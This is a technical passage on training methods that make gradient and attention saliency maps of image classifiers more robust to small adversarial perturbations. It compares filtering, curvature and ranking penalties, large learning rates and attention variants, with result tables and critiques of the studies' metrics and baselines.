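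$$\rho = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. The image (0.8, 0.6) has length 1. With weights (3, −2) its lead is 1.2 and its distance to the boundary is 0.33. With weights (4, 3), which point in the same direction as the image, the lead is 5 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. For this one image, the most robust gradient is a scaled copy of the image. A real classifier needs one set of weights for all its images, so its gradient can at best resemble what the images of a class have in common.

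The connection between the angle and the distance to the boundary weakens in a deep network. Inside a linear region the lead is $w^\top x + b$, and the distance is $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$ if the boundary lies in the same region. The angle between $x$ and $w$ doesn't depend on $b$. For the four-pixel image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) and a rival class that always scores 1, $w$ is (1, 1, 0, 0) and $b$ is −1. The cosine is 0.71 and the image's norm is about 1, so the boundary would be about 0.71 away if $b$ were 0. With $b = -1$, it is 0.007 away. If the boundary lies in another region, neither calculation gives the distance.

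Alignment does not make a map stable either. A linear classifier's map never changes, however badly it aligns with the image, and adversarial training can favour a network whose map is unstable. For example, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.01 can lower the four-pixel network's score from 1.01 to 0.99. If we replace that network with the average of the two sums, $(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)/2$, the map is always (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the same attacker can lower the score from 1.005 to 0.985. Adversarial training favours the original network on this image because its worst score is higher, even though its map can flip within the same limit.

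### Adding a filter inside the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, tests whether smoothing the network's internal signals makes adversarially trained maps more stable. Its smoothing block blurs each feature map $A$ with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}(A)\big)$$

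The block comes after the first convolutional or residual block and remains in the deployed network, so one backward pass still gives that network's exact gradient.

The researchers trained three versions of each network and computed maps for 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score equally and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. To measure output-side stability, they divided the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and took the largest value among nearby images with the same prediction. The table gives results for the plain gradient. Imagenette consists of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

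| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side ratio (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side ratio | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
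| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side ratio | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened the output-side ratio. The Gaussian filter reversed part of that worsening, though almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and never brought the ratio back to its level under ordinary training. Other filters sometimes did better. With a mean filter, the ratio on Imagenette fell to 2.52, below that of the ordinarily trained network.

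The ratio may exaggerate the harm from adversarial training. An adversarially trained network's output scores should change less when the input changes slightly, which shrinks the denominator. If two networks' maps change equally but one network's output scores change half as much, its ratio is twice as high. The relative change in the map is also divided by each pixel's original saliency score, so a sparse map with many scores near zero tends to have a high ratio.

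Under random noise, both adversarially trained versions had more stable maps than the ordinary network, and the filter made the maps more stable still. When the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how much the prediction worsened, they found no general loss of faithfulness. But they report no attacks designed to change the maps, and random noise is a weak test of resistance to such attacks.

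They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps of 20 images from the three versions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
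| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred the filtered maps. But the images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate, so participants placed more trust in the worse classifiers. The study measured how convincing the maps were, not whether they helped anyone spot a wrong prediction.

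### Penalising changes in the map

A more direct approach adds the map's instability to the training loss. The general form is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \big\|\nabla_x S(x+\delta) - \nabla_x S(x)\big\|\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Replacing the second term with $\lambda\|H(x)\|$ penalises curvature at the training image itself and avoids the search for $\delta$. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) are well-known examples of this approach, though methods differ in the map and the distance they use.

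Training lowers a penalty by differentiating it with respect to the parameters. This penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, so training needs mixed second derivatives, $\partial^2 S/\partial\theta\,\partial x$. For a single unit $S = g(wx)$, the map is $w\,g'(wx)$, and its derivative with respect to the weight is

$$g'(wx) + w\,x\,g''(wx)$$

For a ReLU, $g''$ is zero wherever it exists, so the penalty's gradient can shrink the unit's weights but has no term that depends on where the unit switches on. In the four-pixel network, the penalty can reduce the weights of $h_1$, which set the size of the jump, but its gradient doesn't push the boundary away from the image. Smooth units restore the missing term because their $g''$ is not zero everywhere.

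A curvature penalty depends on second derivatives, so training the network to lower it requires differentiating once more. The full matrix $H$ for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would have about 22.7 billion entries, so software estimates the curvature along chosen directions, for example by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

### Keeping the top pixels on top

A small change in the map can still change how its pixels rank. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two perturbed versions of a map. The version closer to the original by distance shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other shared 92%.

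Lower curvature alone doesn't solve this. In the earlier softplus maps of the four-pixel network, reducing $\beta$ from 100 to 10 made the map move much less when the image changed, but it also reduced the gap between the pairs from 0.46 to 0.04. The small movement that remained was enough to reverse the ranking.

Chen and colleagues therefore reward the gaps as well. Number the pixels from highest to lowest score, and let $I_i$ be the score of pixel $i$. Their training method, R2ET, minimises

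$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \big(I_i(x) - I_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|\Big]$$

The middle term widens the gap between each top-$k$ pixel and each of the others, and the last keeps the gaps from changing quickly. The objective comes from a bound on the average gap along lines from the image to its perturbed copies. If $H_i$ is the gradient of pixel $i$'s score, the bound is

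$$\text{average gap} \;\ge\; I_i(x) - I_j(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big\|_2$$

Computing the bound takes 2 backward passes per training image, while measuring the average directly with 10 perturbed copies and 10 points on each line would take 200. A faster version compares only $k$ pairs around the cut-off, where a swap is most likely. Chen and colleagues report more stable rankings than with curvature penalties or adversarial training, without loss of accuracy.

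The average gap is an imperfect measure of how stable a ranking is. A gap of 0.3 on half of a line and −0.1 on the other half averages 0.1, although the order is wrong on the second half. The method also rewards a network for relying on $k$ pixels much more than on the rest. If the evidence for a class is spread evenly over an object, the training makes the map easier to rank by changing what the network uses.

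### Using a larger learning rate

In May 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proposed a method that takes less computation, which is to raise the learning rate until training is almost unstable. Training multiplies the gradient of the loss by the learning rate $\eta$ to get each change in the parameters.

Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots the minimum and leaves $\theta$ further from it than before. A learning rate of 0.005 allows curvatures up to 400, while a rate of 0.5 allows only 4. A large rate therefore confines training to flat minima.

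This flatness concerns the parameters, while a saliency map depends on the pixels. The first layer links the two because it multiplies them together. For a score $f(wx)$ with one weight and one pixel, the derivatives are $x f'$ and $w f'$, so

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \frac{w}{x}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial w}$$

A score that reacts weakly to its weight also reacts weakly to its pixel, unless the weight is large compared with the pixel. For a whole network, the paper combines two known results into

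$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c\,\eta}$$

Here $G_x$ and $G_\theta$ are the dominant parts of the loss's curvature with respect to pixels and parameters, respectively, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of all eigenvalues. The factor $c$ compares the size of each layer's input with the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the pixels.

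The theory makes three assumptions:

- Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant rate and has nearly converged to a stable minimum.
- The loss is twice differentiable in both pixels and parameters.
- The factor $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

The researchers checked the third assumption on a three-layer network for handwritten digits and found that $c$ did rise. Sensitivity in the same network fell well before convergence. They warn that the link may not hold with adaptive optimisers, which set a separate step size for each parameter. The second assumption fails at the kinks of a ReLU network.

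The paper calls the result a proof that a larger learning rate gives lower input curvature, but the argument shows only that a larger rate lowers the upper bound on that curvature. With $c = 1$, a network trained at a rate of 0.005 may have an input curvature of 1, far below its bound of 400, while one trained at 0.5 has an input curvature of 4. The researchers note that the parameter curvature closely tracks $2/\eta$ in practice as the rate increases, which makes such a case less likely. The claim therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

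### The comparison on Imagenette

The experiments used ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch. The maps are gradients of the negative log-probability. Sensitivity is the distance between the maps before and after an attack, with both scaled to length 1. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Each average covers 500 images.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | Sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | Sensitivity |
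|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet-50, the large learning rate reduced the typical rotation of the saliency map from about 36 degrees to about 6. It took no more computation than ordinary training, while the explicit penalty took about four times as long. The penalty is on the length of the gradient, which also limits curvature because $G_x$ consists of products of first derivatives. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

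The sensitivity of 0.00 came with an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, so it is not a success. A softplus unit with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 for an input of 0, where a ReLU outputs 0. These offsets probably accumulate over 50 layers until the image has little effect on the output, which makes the map stable. Training with softplus units from the start avoided this collapse and produced maps as stable as those from the large learning rate, but accuracy was 2 points lower than the untreated network's.

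The transformer gained less because its gradient maps were already fairly stable. Training diverged when all its parameters had the same large learning rate, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer.

The choice of baseline may exaggerate the benefit of the large learning rate. The untreated ResNet-50 was trained at a rate of 0.005 and the treated one at 0.5. Every other method also used the low rate, partly because several of them diverge at higher ones. Since the large rate improved accuracy by 6 points, the low one was probably a poor choice, and someone who already tunes the rate for accuracy may have most of the benefit. The adversarial training of ResNet-50 also limited perturbations to 0.0001, at most about a fortieth of a grey level, so it was a very weak test of adversarial training.

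The attack was small, limiting the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 1 after standardising the pixel values. If the pixels' standard deviation is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is typical of photographs, that length is about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. In the running example, the length can be up to 12.2.

The attack may also have missed the worst directions. Most earlier attacks on ReLU networks replaced the ReLUs with softplus units during the search. The researchers kept the ReLUs because the log-probability still has second derivatives with them. But inside a linear region, its gradient changes only as the class probabilities change, so the search gets no information about the ReLU boundaries. In a separate test with random perturbations, the large-rate ResNet-50 had an average sensitivity of 0.15, higher than the 0.10 found by the attack. The worst-case sensitivity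 can't be lower than the average over perturbations of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack was weak. The true sensitivities may be well above those in the table.

Using a different saliency method reduced sensitivity almost as much as changing the training. On the ResNet-50 without this training, gradient times input had a sensitivity of 0.12 and integrated gradients 0.10. As in the 2019 attacks, part of this stability may come from multiplying the gradients by the input or by its difference from the baseline.

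Results on smaller images were mixed. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the large rate lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, adversarial training lowered it to 0.18, and the explicit penalty raised it. The large rate also raised the sensitivity of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.14.

### Maps made from attention

Many users of vision transformers take their maps from the attention weights instead of the gradient. In the usual design, a softmax makes each patch's weights add up to 1.

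The larger learning rate didn't make these maps more stable, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* attributes this to their entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. With two patches, the entropy is 0.69 when both weights are 0.5, and 0 when one patch has all the weight. If an attacker can push the entropy to 0, the weights can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.68, each weight stays between 0.42 and 0.58, and the largest possible move is 0.23. A larger learning rate produces larger attention parameters, which allow more uneven weights, so an attacker can change the map more.

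The table compares ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with a version that uses an unnormalised product instead of the softmax. The attack used more and larger steps than the one on gradient maps, so these values aren't comparable with those for gradient maps.

| Map | Softmax, untreated | Softmax, large rate | Unnormalised, untreated | Unnormalised, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
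| Mean of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax attention, the large rate made the rollout maps almost three times as sensitive. The explicit penalty had a similar effect, raising the figure to 0.30. However, the untreated network's maps were stable largely because its attention weights were almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, so the maps barely distinguished one patch from another. The large rate lowered the entropy to 5.03, which made the maps more informative as well as easier to attack.

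Without normalisation, the large rate made three of the five maps more stable and one less stable. The improvement appeared only with the GELU activation function, not with similar ones such as softplus, and the researchers leave open why. Changing the attention layer also rules out reusing the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

### A retrained network is a different network

All of these methods require access to training, which someone who uses a model through a service doesn't have. The evidence also comes from modest settings. The learning-rate study leaves larger datasets, such as the full ImageNet, and transformers that start from pretrained weights to future work.

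A more basic limitation is that the stable map explains the retrained network rather than the original one. Zhang and Zhu tested how much adversarial training changes what a network relies on. They used style transfer to replace the textures in photographs while keeping the shapes, then measured each network's accuracy on the altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly. To check whether lower accuracy alone could explain a difference, they also tested an ordinary network that they had trained too briefly.

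| Network (Tiny ImageNet) | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy after style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Adversarially trained, largest limit | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The adversarially trained network was much less affected by the loss of texture, but the undertrained one was not, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. A map that follows an object's outline may therefore be correct for the adversarially trained network but wrong for the original, which relied more on texture.

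In the pathology case from the first section, a clinician can't learn why the hospital's classifier called a slide malignant by examining a second network trained to produce better maps. The hospital would have to use the second network for diagnosis too, and accept any loss of accuracy. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, adversarial training with the largest perturbation limit reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Zhu's network from 83.3% to 66.4%.
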